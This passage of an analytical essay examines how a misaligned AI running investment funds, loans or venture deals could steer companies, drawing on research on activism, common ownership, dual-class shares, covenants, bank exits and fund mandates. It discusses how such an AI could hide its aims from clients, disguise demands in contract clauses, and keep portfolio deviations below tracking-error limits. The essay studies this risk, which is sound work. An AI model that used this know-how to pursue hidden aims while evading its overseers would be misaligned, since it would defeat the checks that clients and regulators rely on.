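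A persuasive AI could copy this approach with very little capital, but its candidates would have to appeal to investors who wanted higher returns, which rules out many of the aims a misaligned AI might have. For example, it could ask a struggling chipmaker to expand if expansion looked profitable, but it would find it much harder to win support for a factory that would lose money.

Winning three of the twelve board seats also did not give Engine No. 1 control of Exxon. The new directors could raise questions and see internal papers, but the other nine could outvote them. Exxon continued to invest in oil, agreeing in 2023 to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. The new directors may have changed other decisions, but nobody can observe what Exxon would have done without them.

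### What activist investors usually achieve

Exxon was an unusual target because of its size. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) studied American campaigns between 2001 and 2006 by activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company to press for changes. The funds seldom tried to take control and typically began with a little over 6 per cent of the shares. They got all or part of what they asked for in about two-thirds of cases. Share prices rose about 7 per cent around the announcement of a campaign, and afterwards the companies paid out more cash and replaced their chief executives more often.

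This is the best evidence that a small block can make companies do things they would not otherwise have done. It probably overstates what a block can do in general, because activists choose companies where they expect to win and mostly ask for things other shareholders already want, such as higher dividends or the sale of a weak division.

The long-run benefits to shareholders are in doubt. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019), deHaan, Larcker and McClure found that the gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, whose average market value was $22 million. Larger targets showed no significant gain. Whether shareholders profited matters little to the question of power, though, because a company that sells a division at a hedge fund's demand has given in to the fund even if the sale was a mistake.

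Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018) later found in *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?* that target companies cut their research spending yet produced more patents. So activists can influence investment decisions, which formally belong to the board, mainly by making companies concentrate on fewer things. An AI that wanted more of something built would usually need to get a company to spend cash on a project its managers dislike, which is much harder than getting it to return cash to shareholders.

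### Owning all the competitors

A large fund manager usually owns shares in every big company in an industry. Some economists think this makes the companies compete less, even if the manager never asks them to.

Suppose a manager owns 5 per cent of each of two airlines. If one airline cuts its fares, it earns an extra £10 million and its rival loses £15 million. An investor who owned 5 per cent of only the first airline would gain £500,000. The manager would gain the same £500,000 but lose £750,000 on the rival, so it would prefer the first airline not to cut fares.

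*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that common ownership had raised US air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. It compared fares on air routes as the overlap between the airlines' owners changed, partly because BlackRock bought another large fund manager in 2009. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) attributed this result to changes in the airlines' market shares, which feed into the usual measure of common ownership, and to the earlier paper's treatment of the shareholders of bankrupt airlines. When it corrected for these, the effect disappeared.

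Researchers also dispute how owners could produce such an effect. Nobody has shown fund managers telling airlines what to charge. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't require such instructions. It found that companies with more common owners tie their executives' pay less closely to performance, which gives the executives less reason to compete for market share. If that is right, an allocator could weaken competition just by not pushing for stronger incentives. This would suit an AI that wanted to avoid attention, though it could only make a whole industry less competitive and couldn't target a particular project.

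American states are testing a more direct version of the claim in court. In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their holdings in eight listed coal companies. The states accuse the three managers of using these holdings to cut coal production (Farah 2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*). According to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, the states allege that the managers together owned more than 30 per cent of some leading producers, such as Peabody.

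In August 2025 the judge, Jeremy Kernodle, let most of the case go ahead. He wrote that the states had "identified enough circumstantial evidence to suggest" an agreement to press for lower output, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). BlackRock called the theory absurd and State Street denied any collusion. *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the conduct behind the ruling: the managers had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, held meetings with the coal companies and voted alike on disclosure. At that stage a judge decides only whether the accusation is plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers reduced coal output. Power stations had also been switching from coal to cheaper gas for years, so any effect the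 shareholders had is hard to isolate.

Vanguard settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million and not to use its shareholdings to influence companies' environmental practices, according to Argus Media's *States, Vanguard settle on coal suit* (2026). The Climate Litigation Database records that it also promised to make reasonable efforts to offer its investors a choice over how their shares are voted. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit. In May 2026 they were asking the judge to drop some of the claims, arguing that too many other markets lie between their investments and household electricity bills, according to the legal news service Law360. NTD reported that the trial should take place in 2028. Texas elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, as its attorney general in November 2026, so the state's lead lawyer in the case will change long before the trial.

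The case matters for an AI allocator mostly because of the evidence the states used. They relied on public pledges, memberships and votes, and had no secret order to cut production. An AI that hid its aims would leave less evidence of this kind, though it would also lose whatever influence comes from stating its aims openly.

### Founders who keep the votes

Many companies limit what outside shareholders can do by giving some shares more votes than others. If a fraction s of the shares carries k votes each and the rest carry one, the privileged shares hold this fraction of the votes:

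ks/(ks + 1 − s)

At Meta, the owner of Facebook, the privileged shares carry ten votes each. At the time of the 2025 annual meeting, these shares made up about 13.6 per cent of the company, and Mark Zuckerberg owned nearly all of them, which gave him about 61 per cent of the votes. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but the proposals have failed even though most of the votes outside his control supported them. Even investors who owned all of Meta's other shares could not replace a director against his wishes.

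Such arrangements are becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31. Investors have little reason to insist on equal votes when they see the returns Ritter found: technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly.

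Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, has gone further than Meta. It listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News. The shares on offer amounted to roughly 6 per cent of the company. Its structure, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out, separates votes from money almost completely:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
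|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

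The special share held by Anthropic's co-founders pays no dividends, and new share issues cannot dilute it. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company, and the share would preserve their majority even after they did so. The trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

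An AI that directed all the publicly traded shares would therefore still lose every ordinary vote in which the founders agreed. But when most of the co-founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share split in the same way as the Class A votes, so a large block of ordinary shares could decide the result. The special share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it, though the trust would still elect most of the board.

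These measures protect companies from all investors, including those who might want to correct a bad decision. If an AI system gained great influence over the founders, outside shareholders could not stop it by voting.

### Staggered boards and poison pills

Companies without a controlling founder have other defences, such as a staggered board, where shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year. A challenger who wins every seat up for election still holds a minority and has to win again a year later to take control. Exxon elects its whole board every year, so Engine No. 1 could have sought more seats.

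In the mid-2020s about one in ten S&P 500 companies had a staggered board, down from more than half in the early 2000s. Large fund managers voted against them for years, which is an example of shareholders changing companies. Staggered boards remain common at smaller companies, and most newly listed companies start with them.

A poison pill stops an investor from building a large block. If anyone's stake crosses a limit, often between 10 and 20 per cent, the board lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor buys 15, which crosses the limit. If the other shareholders buy one new share at half price for each of their 85 shares, the total rises to 185 and the investor's stake falls from 15 per cent to 8. The investor also loses money, because the discounted shares reduce the value of the old ones.

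Only a few large companies have a poison pill in force at any one time, but the others are not necessarily less protected, because an American board can usually adopt one in a day without asking shareholders. Twitter's board did so in April 2022 after Elon Musk bought about 9 per cent of the company. Because of the pill, Musk had to negotiate with the board, which agreed to sell him the company ten days after adopting it.

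Pills have limits too. In 2021 a Delaware court struck down a pill at Williams, a pipeline company, that took effect at 5 per cent of the shares and counted investors together even if they merely acted in parallel. A pill also does not stop a holder of 9 per cent from persuading others to vote for new directors. It would restrict an AI that tried to build a coalition much less than one that tried to buy control.

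### Rules on large holders and their campaigns

An investor that owns more than 5 per cent of an American company has to disclose its holding. If it doesn't intend to influence control of the company, it can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which requires much more detail, including the purpose of the investment. A fund manager with thousands of holdings relies on the short form, because filing the long one for each company would be a huge burden.

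The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, has made it easier for managers to lose that privilege. In February 2025 it tightened its guidance for managers that press companies on environmental and social matters, and BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies. According to Almazora's *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (2026), the SEC clarified in September 2026 that routine conversations with companies were fine, and a month later published the results of its investigation into the 2021 Exxon vote. It brought no charges, but warned that a manager could lose the right to use the short form by belonging to a group that promotes rival directors.

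The prospect of extra paperwork can evidently make the world's largest shareholders talk less to the companies they own. An AI working inside one of these investment firms would face the same limits, because the firm's lawyers would stop it from running open campaigns. The rules would restrict an AI less if it voted without campaigning, and they do little about holdings below 5 per cent. Investors who agree to act together have to count their shares together, but it is unclear whether this would apply to several funds that used the same AI and had never spoken to each other.

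In September 2026 the SEC also proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which determines when a company must put a shareholder's proposal on its ballot. State law and each company's own rules would decide instead. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the agency argued that the rule exceeds its legal powers and has kept states from developing their own rules. It also proposed to give companies more freedom to use the votes shareholders entrust to them against proposals not on the ballot, although shareholders could opt out. The changes are not yet final.

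Texas already offers an example of what state rules might look like. Since September 2025, a listed company based there has been able to accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least 3 per cent of the votes, or $1 million of shares, for six months. Those shareholders must also seek support from holders of at least two-thirds of the votes. Another 2025 Texas law lets companies require a stake of up to 3 per cent, which is $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, before a shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3 per cent requirement within days.

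Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, changed its law in March 2025. Controlling shareholders can now do deals with their own companies with less risk of a lawsuit, provided that independent directors or the other shareholders approve. The law also narrows the range of internal documents that investors can demand. Shareholders with less than a third of the votes generally no longer count as controlling, however much influence they have in practice, so they do not owe other investors a controller's duties.

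Most of these changes weaken small shareholders more than large ones. A church fund with $50,000 of shares may lose its only way to raise a question, while a manager with 7 per cent of a company meets every threshold. The Delaware law would give an AI-run fund with 30 per cent of a company some protection from lawsuits by other investors. Overall, though, the changes strengthen boards and founders, and a large holder that wants to replace directors still has to persuade other shareholders.

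In 2025 Exxon began inviting individual shareholders to give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends, which makes it harder for a challenger to win. A challenger with 10 per cent of the votes normally needs about 44 per cent of the rest. If holders of another 10 per cent have already committed to the board, the challenger needs half of the remaining votes. *City of Hollywood Complaint* (2025), a lawsuit against the company and its directors, calls the programme a device to keep the board in power. Shareholder groups including As You Sow asked the SEC to reconsider it.

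### Companies that pay for their own investment

Profits are another defence, and unlike the others they require no legal arrangements. In the Federal Reserve's national accounts, American companies outside finance have, as a group, generated enough cash to cover all or nearly all of their capital spending in most years. Since the 1980s, they have also generally bought back more shares than they have sold.

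Meta is an extreme case. In 2025 it took in about $116 billion of cash from its operations and spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Because Meta could fund those projects itself, investors who disliked them could not stop them by withholding money. They could sell their shares or vote against Zuckerberg, but he controls most of the votes.

Profits alone do not protect a board from being voted out. A rich company can attract activист investors who want its cash paid out to shareholders. A company is hardest to influence when it has both large profits and a founder with most of the votes, as several of the biggest technology companies do. If a misaligned AI cared mainly about computing, the companies it most wanted to steer would be among those that ordinary shareholders can influence least.

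The cost of building AI is starting to weaken this defence. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 to help pay for its plans. Anthropic has strong legal protection from its shareholders, but Mowshowitz calculated from its filing that it had $131 billion in hand before it listed, against roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. The difference will have to come from future customers or from investors, and investors who supply new money can set conditions that existing shareholders cannot.

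## Supplying new money: start-up funding, buyouts and loans

A company that sells new shares or takes out a loan has to agree terms with whoever provides the money. Suppose a start-up has £2 million in cash and spends £250,000 a month more than it earns, so it will run out in eight months. An investor offers £5 million if the founders drop one product, give the investor a board seat and ask permission before borrowing. If they sign and then ignore the terms, the investor can take them to court. Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange gets no such promises.

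Berk and van Binsbergen found that divestment does very little, but they expect direct funding to do much more, mainly where it pays for projects that nobody else would fund. A misaligned AI that ran a venture fund or a bank's lending could also easily disguise its demands. Contracts often limit what a company may spend the money on, so a clause that reserved it for computing equipment would look ordinary.

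### What start-up investors ask for

Venture capital firms buy new shares in young private companies. A firm that wants to invest sends the founders a term sheet, which lists its conditions. Negotiations can then take from a few days to a year, according to Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power*.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The investors typically ended up with about half the company and the founders with about 30 per cent. But the contracts set votes and board seats separately from ownership, and many gave the investors more of both if the company did badly. In one case, the investors would take voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure.

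| Who holds a majority (% of funding rounds) | Investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, if managers meet their targets | 53 | 24 | 24 |
| Votes, if they miss them | 69 | 12 | 19 |
| Board seats, when the round closes | 25 | 14 | 61 |
| Board seats, if the company does badly | 36 | 12 | 52 |

When neither the founders nor the investors had a board majority, outsiders they had chosen together usually held the deciding seats. An AI could not take a board seat, because Delaware law requires directors to be human, but it could brief the person who did.

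Investors without a majority can still block some decisions, because venture contracts commonly require their consent for actions such as selling the company, issuing more shares or taking on large debts. Investors can't use a veto to make the founders build anything, but they can trade their consent for something else they want.

Investors can also pay in stages. In about 15 per cent of the rounds, they held back part of the money until the company met certain conditions, and in two rounds they paid only 5 per cent at the start. Founders' need to persuade investors to pay again at each new round probably matters more. The 119 companies had gone through 358 rounds by May 1999, about three each. In 79 per cent of the rounds, investors could demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. About a third of those contracts let them take over the board or sell the company if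 it couldn't repay them.

Most of these powers disappear if the company succeeds. In 95 per cent of the rounds, the investors' special shares would turn into ordinary ones when the company listed on a stock exchange, usually only if the share price had about tripled. An AI that used venture contracts to steer a start-up would therefore lose its special rights just as the company became important, although by then the AI might have chosen the managers and the product.

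Kaplan and Stromberg also counted all the venture firms in a round as one investor, though the typical round had four. So a single fund would often have needed the others' agreement to use the control shown in the table.

### Buying the whole company

In a buyout, an investment firm buys all or most of a company's shares. Most of the money goes to the previous shareholders, so a buyout may not bring the company new funding. But it gives the buyer more power than any other kind of investment.

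The firm usually sets up a new holding company. It might put in £400 million from its clients, borrow £600 million and use the £1 billion to buy every share. The acquired company normally has to repay the debt out of its own profits. The firm now has all the votes and can appoint every director, and the new board can dismiss the chief executive the same day. Staggered boards and poison pills no longer matter, because there are no other shareholders to win over.

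Elon Musk had to negotiate with Twitter's board when he held 9 per cent of the shares, but full ownership gave him far more power. When he completed the $44 billion purchase in October 2022, he immediately dismissed the chief executive and finance chief and became the only director. By the following April he had cut the staff from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500. About $13 billion of the price was debt that Twitter had to repay.

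Full ownership is expensive because shareholders usually want well above the market price before they will sell. A founder with most of the votes can also refuse to sell. An AI working for a buyout firm would find it harder to hide an odd choice than one making thousands of share trades, because buyout firms make only a few purchases a year and spend months examining each one.

### What happens when a borrower breaks its promises

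A lender normally has no vote, but it can write covenants into the loan. These are promises about the company's behaviour or finances, for example that its assets will exceed its debts by at least £100 million. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand the whole loan back immediately, even if the company has never missed a payment, according to Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge*.

Few companies can repay everything at once, so they negotiate. The lender may raise the interest rate, reduce the credit available or insist that the company drop a project. The lender rarely carries out the threat to call in the loan, because the company might fail and the lender would lose money.

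Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that in each year from 1996 to 2008, between 10 and 20 per cent of American non-financial companies reported breaching a loan covenant.

Companies invest less after breaching a covenant, but they might have done so anyway, because companies that breach covenants are often in trouble. To address this, Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, compared companies just above and just below the limit. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion is much like one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender can now intervene. Using loans from 1994 to 2005, they found that a breach reduced quarterly investment by about 1 per cent of the company's capital, a 13 per cent fall from its earlier level.

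For a company with $10 billion of capital, that would be about $100 million a quarter. Even the more generous estimate for selling 2 per cent of such a company's shares was a cut of about $2.6 million a year. Most companies that breach covenants are much smaller, but the gap is so large that lending still looks like by far the stronger route.

The effect also depended on how easily the company could borrow elsewhere. Investment fell by 2.3 per cent of capital a quarter at companies with a single lender, but by only 0.3 per cent at those that borrowed from a large group of banks. It fell by 1.7 per cent at companies that had never dealt with the lender before, and by 0.2 per cent at those with a long history with the lender.

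Lenders also seem to influence who runs the company. Nini and colleagues found that more chief executives left after a breach and the revised loans contained tighter restrictions. In an earlier version of their paper, they also reported that more companies hired turnaround specialists. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 per cent after a breach and that most of the new directors had links to lenders. *Debt Contracting on Management* examines loans that restrict changes of management from the start, a restriction that a lender could use to keep a chief executive it liked.

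Nearly all the effects on spending are cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used American census data to show that the cuts fall mostly on side businesses and less productive sites. Nini and colleagues found that companies' performance improved afterwards, so lenders may mainly be stopping waste. A breach would be useful to a misaligned AI that wanted a company to shrink, but one that wanted more data centres would do better to offer a loan to build them.

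These results come mostly from loans whose covenants the company had to meet all the time. Many riskier companies now borrow on looser ("cov-lite") terms. Crossing a limit under these terms restricts what the company can do next but doesn't hand control to the lender. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that crossing these limits also led to a sudden and significant fall in investment. But lenders have to write such restrictions in advance, so they have less chance to make new demands later.

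### When banks stop lending to coal companies

Lenders can also try to influence an industry by refusing to fund it. Many banks began to announce limits on coal lending after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) collected 126 policy statements from 82 banks and estimated that the banks with such policies had previously supplied 60 per cent of the coal industry's debt. They scored each policy by the proportion of 14 typical deals it would rule out. Barclays scored 0.93, while the Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out little beyond new power stations, scored 0.14.

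They then had to separate the effect of the banks' decisions from the coal companies' own decline, so they used each company's borrowing from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. Of two similar coal companies in the same country, one might have borrowed mainly from Barclays and the other from MUFG, so the first would lose much more of its usual funding.

The companies that relied on stricter banks borrowed less. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to the policies, roughly the typical difference between companies, reduced annual borrowing by about 20 per cent, or about 15 per cent in Green and Vallee's later figures from September 2024. The same increase in exposure made a company's coal power stations 41 per cent more likely to close in any given year after 2015. The policies reduced borrowing most for small companies and for those that did little besides coal.

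One example is CONSOL Energy, an American coal producer with a $400 million credit line. When it renewed the line, nine banks left, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, withdrawing about $280 million. Other banks, several of them small and local, replaced about half of that, so the new line was $260 million. Across the industry, Green and Vallee found no clear sign that other banks or new shareholders made up for the lost loans, though there is weak evidence in the later figures that lenders other than banks provided a little more.

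The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies have reduced emissions by 0.62 gigatons. That is less than 2 per cent of the world's annual emissions from energy use. The estimate may be too high, because Green and Vallee compared more exposed companies with less exposed ones, and some of the less exposed may have produced more as their rivals shrank. The industry as a whole can still borrow. Banks provided it with more than $385 billion in three years, and their lending was rising again, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025), which summarises research by campaign groups.

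### When the US government put pressure on banks

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which pressed some banks to stop serving legal but controversial businesses, such as gun dealers, tobacco sellers and online gambling companies. The department sent 60 subpoenas between February and August of that year, and banks feared heavy penalties if they did not comply. The government ended the programme in 2017 after criticism in Congress.

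*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million to 5,670 affected companies. The government seems to have chosen which banks to pressure more or less arbitrarily, since they resembled other banks in size, profits and lending to these industries. The researchers could therefore compare similar companies in the same industry and state whose banks came under pressure at different times or not at all.

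The targeted banks cut the credit they offered to small and medium-sized companies in these industries by about 10 per cent and shortened their loans by about two months, but did not cut credit to large companies. Most of the affected companies found other banks willing to lend on similar terms, so their total credit, investment and profits did not change. Some large, profitable companies arranged extra credit, perhaps in case their banks dropped them later. Only small companies with heavy debts ended up with less credit. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, compared the operation to turning off one tap in a row of running ones, according to the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans*.

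The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of how many lenders withdrew. Banks that had supplied most of coal's debt adopted exit policies, whereas Operation Choke Point reached only some banks. Sachdeva and colleagues say it is unclear what would have happened if the government had targeted every regulated bank at once, because foreign banks and private lenders might have stepped in. The kind of loan also matters. A coal power station needs a very large, long-term loan, usually from a group of banks that know the business well, while a gun dealer that needs a few million dollars can borrow from another nearby bank.

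Coal may also have been a bad prospect for every lender. The legal scholar Alperen Gözlügöl argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026) that this is why some studies find few replacements for departing banks. He also argues that most research on lenders' exits finds little effect. When Australian banks stopped lending to coal companies, Japanese and Chinese lenders took over. Green and Vallee's comparison within countries makes it unlikely that coal's decline alone explains the fall in borrowing, but it could explain why so few other lenders wanted the business.

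An AI-run lender acting alone would therefore have little influence over a healthy company by refusing to fund it. Secrecy might help the lender somewhat, as it might help a large seller of shares. Gözlügöl notes that other lenders usually worry when a bank drops a single borrower, but not when it announces that it is leaving an entire industry.

### Companies that need outside money

The most exposed companies need more money soon and have few places to get it. Many start-ups are in this position, as are companies that depend on one lender and companies with heavy debts, which they may have to refinance in a bad year. Nearly half of the companies in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample had no revenue at the first round they studied. A company with steady profits and many banks willing to lend to it can refuse any condition it dislikes.

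Building AI data centres has made some very large companies depend on outside money, to varying degrees. Oracle, the software company, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling shares and debt. It sold $25 billion of bonds almost immediately, and investors placed orders for about five times that amount. An investor who refused to buy unless Oracle changed its plans would have lost its place to another investor.

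CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is in a weaker position. It lost money in 2025 on revenue of about $5 billion, and at the start of 2026 it planned to spend at least $30 billion that year. Much of its borrowing is secured on its chips and its contracts with customers. In 2024 it broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan without missing a payment, and the lenders, led by the investment firm Blackstone, waived the breaches. They had good reason to, since the company was growing quickly and the loan paid a high interest rate. A lender that wanted CoreWeave to build elsewhere, or to favour a different customer, could have asked for that in return for the waiver.

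Even a dominant funder may have little influence over a company that can raise money elsewhere. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana, and one bond investor, Pimco, bought about $18 billion of the debt. But Meta also sold $30 billion of bonds that month, so if Pimco had demanded a say in how Meta ran the site, Meta could probably have raised the money without it.

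### Start-ups that choose their investors

Several investors often compete to fund the most promising start-ups, so the founders can reject anyone who wants control. Even in the 1990s, founders kept a majority of the votes in 38 per cent of first funding rounds, provided they met their targets. Amazon and Google have since put billions of dollars into Anthropic, mostly for non-voting shares.

Investors in such companies can still attach conditions to their money. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but said it would reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October. OpenAI's leaders also wanted the change because it would make raising money easier, so outsiders cannot tell how much SoftBank's condition mattered.

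## Mandates and benchmarks: how far an allocator can depart from its instructions

An allocator that wanted to steer companies would first have to satisfy its own clients. A misaligned AI could pursue its aim without breaking the terms of its mandate, so its influence over companies would depend a lot on how much freedom those terms leave.

### What a mandate fixes

The investment policy of the Public Employees Pension Plan (2026), a Canadian scheme whose members bear the investment risk, lists eight kinds of asset that its managers may buy, from shares to farmland. An appendix for each manager narrows the list. The plan may put no more than 10 per cent of its assets into one company, counting shares and debt together, and it may borrow only to cover gaps of up to 90 days. Each manager has a benchmark and usually a target for beating it. For managers who pick listed shares, the target ranges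 from half a percentage point a year for large Canadian companies to two points for emerging markets. No single mandate can exceed 15.4 per cent of the plan's equity portfolio.

Norway's oil fund is larger, at about $2 trillion, but works in a similar way. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires written terms for every portfolio, including a list of permitted investments and risk limits. At least 60 per cent of the share portfolio must overlap with the benchmark. No outside manager may run more than 0.5 per cent of the fund, or about $10 billion.

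The finance ministry limits the Norwegian fund's tracking error to 1.25 per cent, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*. The average shortfall in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases should also not exceed 3.75 percentage points. This second limit catches portfolios that follow the benchmark closely in most years but could fall far behind in a bad one.

### The legal caps

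The law also limits funds that sell to the public. Under the U.S. Congress' *Investment Company Act of 1940* (1940), a fund that calls itself diversified must follow two rules with at least three-quarters of its assets. It may not put more than 5 per cent of its total assets into any one company or hold more than 10 per cent of that company's voting shares. Cash, government bonds and holdings in other funds are exempt. Neither rule applies to the remaining quarter of the assets or to funds that register as non-diversified.

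The main European rules cover UCITS funds, the standard type of fund for ordinary savers in the European Union. *Article 52*, published by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, caps a fund's holding in one company at 5 per cent of its assets. Member states may raise this cap to 10 per cent, provided that holdings above 5 per cent total no more than 40 per cent of the fund. Index trackers have higher limits because an index may contain a few very large companies. They may hold 20 per cent in one company, or 35 per cent in some conditions, according to FESE (2024), which represents European stock exchanges. ESMA's *Issuer concentration* (2023) confirms that the 40 per cent limit does not apply to them.

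Under European law, ESMA's *Article 56* forbids a manager to acquire voting shares that would give it "significant influence" over a company's management, with the holdings of all its common UCITS funds counted together. The article sets no percentage and leaves national law to define the term. A single fund may hold no more than 10 per cent of a company's non-voting shares and no more than 10 per cent of its debt. The American cap on votes applies to each fund separately, so a manager with several funds can hold well over 10 per cent of a company. Neither the European nor the American caps apply to hedge funds.

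### Who checks, and how often

At the Canadian plan, the administrator, Plannera, checks daily how much money each manager has and measures their returns every quarter. But Plannera and an outside consultant are only required to review each manager's holdings and trades once a year. Between reviews, the plan relies on compliance reports that each manager signs every quarter. A manager that breaks a limit must promptly report it and propose a remedy. An AI that prepared these reports would be reporting on itself, though lying would be risky because the plan's custodian keeps its own record of the shares.

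American public funds report their monthly holdings to the SEC, but the public sees only one month in three (Alston & Bird, 2026). In 2024 the SEC decided to publish every month's holdings, then postponed the change. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) would keep publication quarterly, with a 60-day delay, partly because outsiders could use fresher data to trade against the funds. If a fund bought a share on 1 January, the public would not see it until the end of May.

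Most of these checks establish whether a position is within the limits. They reveal much less about why the allocator wanted it.

### How large a stake the limits allow

Suppose a fund has a tracking-error limit of 2 per cent and holds every share in the same proportion as its benchmark, except one. Any difference between its return and the benchmark's then comes from that one share, so:

tracking error ≈ extra weight × the share's own risk

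The extra weight is the share's weight in the fund minus its weight in the benchmark. The share's own risk is the yearly standard deviation of its return relative to the rest of the benchmark. If this risk is 30 per cent, the extra weight can reach 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent of the portfolio.

For a fund with $100 billion, that is $6.7 billion, which would buy 13.3 per cent of a company worth $50 billion. If the benchmark covers a market worth $50 trillion, the fund already owns 0.2 per cent of every company in it, so its total stake would be 13.5 per cent.

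The legal caps bind sooner. A diversified American fund of this size reaches the cap of 5 per cent of its assets at $5 billion. That stake is also 10 per cent of the company, so the fund reaches the cap on votes at the same point. The cap on votes binds first for a smaller company, and the cap on assets binds first for a larger one. The table shows the largest percentage of the company that the $100 billion fund could hold under each limit, if every share carries one vote.

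| Company's value | Tracking error of 2% | 5% of the fund's assets | 10% of the votes | Largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 67% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 13.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $200 billion | 3.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |

If the fund used its unrestricted quarter, tracking error would become the tightest limit. The same would apply to a European fund in a country that allows 10 per cent per company, unless the regulator decided that 13.5 per cent of the votes gave the fund significant influence.

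A stake of 10 per cent would make the fund one of the company's largest shareholders, but it would still lose most votes where the board had wide support. The stake would have only a small effect on the company's investment through the share price. If buying 1 per cent of a company raises its price by 2 per cent, buying 10 per cent would lower the return shareholders require by about two-thirds of a percentage point. If a quarter of this reached the discount rate, a company with $10 billion of capital would invest about $13 million more a year. Even this increase depends on the higher estimates of how much trading moves prices, and some economists explain that price response partly by mandates.

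The fund has much less power to punish a company than to support it. When it follows the benchmark, it owns only 0.2 per cent of the company, and it can't sell more than that unless its mandate lets it sell borrowed shares.

Spreading the money over many companies lets the fund depart further from its benchmark in total, but less in each company. If the fund bought extra shares in 25 companies whose own risks were unrelated, it could hold 1.3 per cent of its assets above the benchmark weight in each, or 33 per cent altogether. An AI that wanted to expand one industry couldn't go that far, because companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.3 between their own risks, the limit falls to 0.47 per cent in each company and less than 12 per cent in total. The extra 0.47 per cent would buy under 1 per cent of each $50 billion company.

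### Why returns are a weak alarm

Clients who never looked at the holdings might still hope to notice a hidden aim because it cost them money. Suppose the AI puts the full 6.7 per cent into a company whose shares return 3 percentage points a year less than the alternatives. The fund then loses 0.2 per cent a year, or $200 million on $100 billion. To tell this from bad luck, a client can calculate a test statistic:

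t = (yearly shortfall / tracking error) × √years

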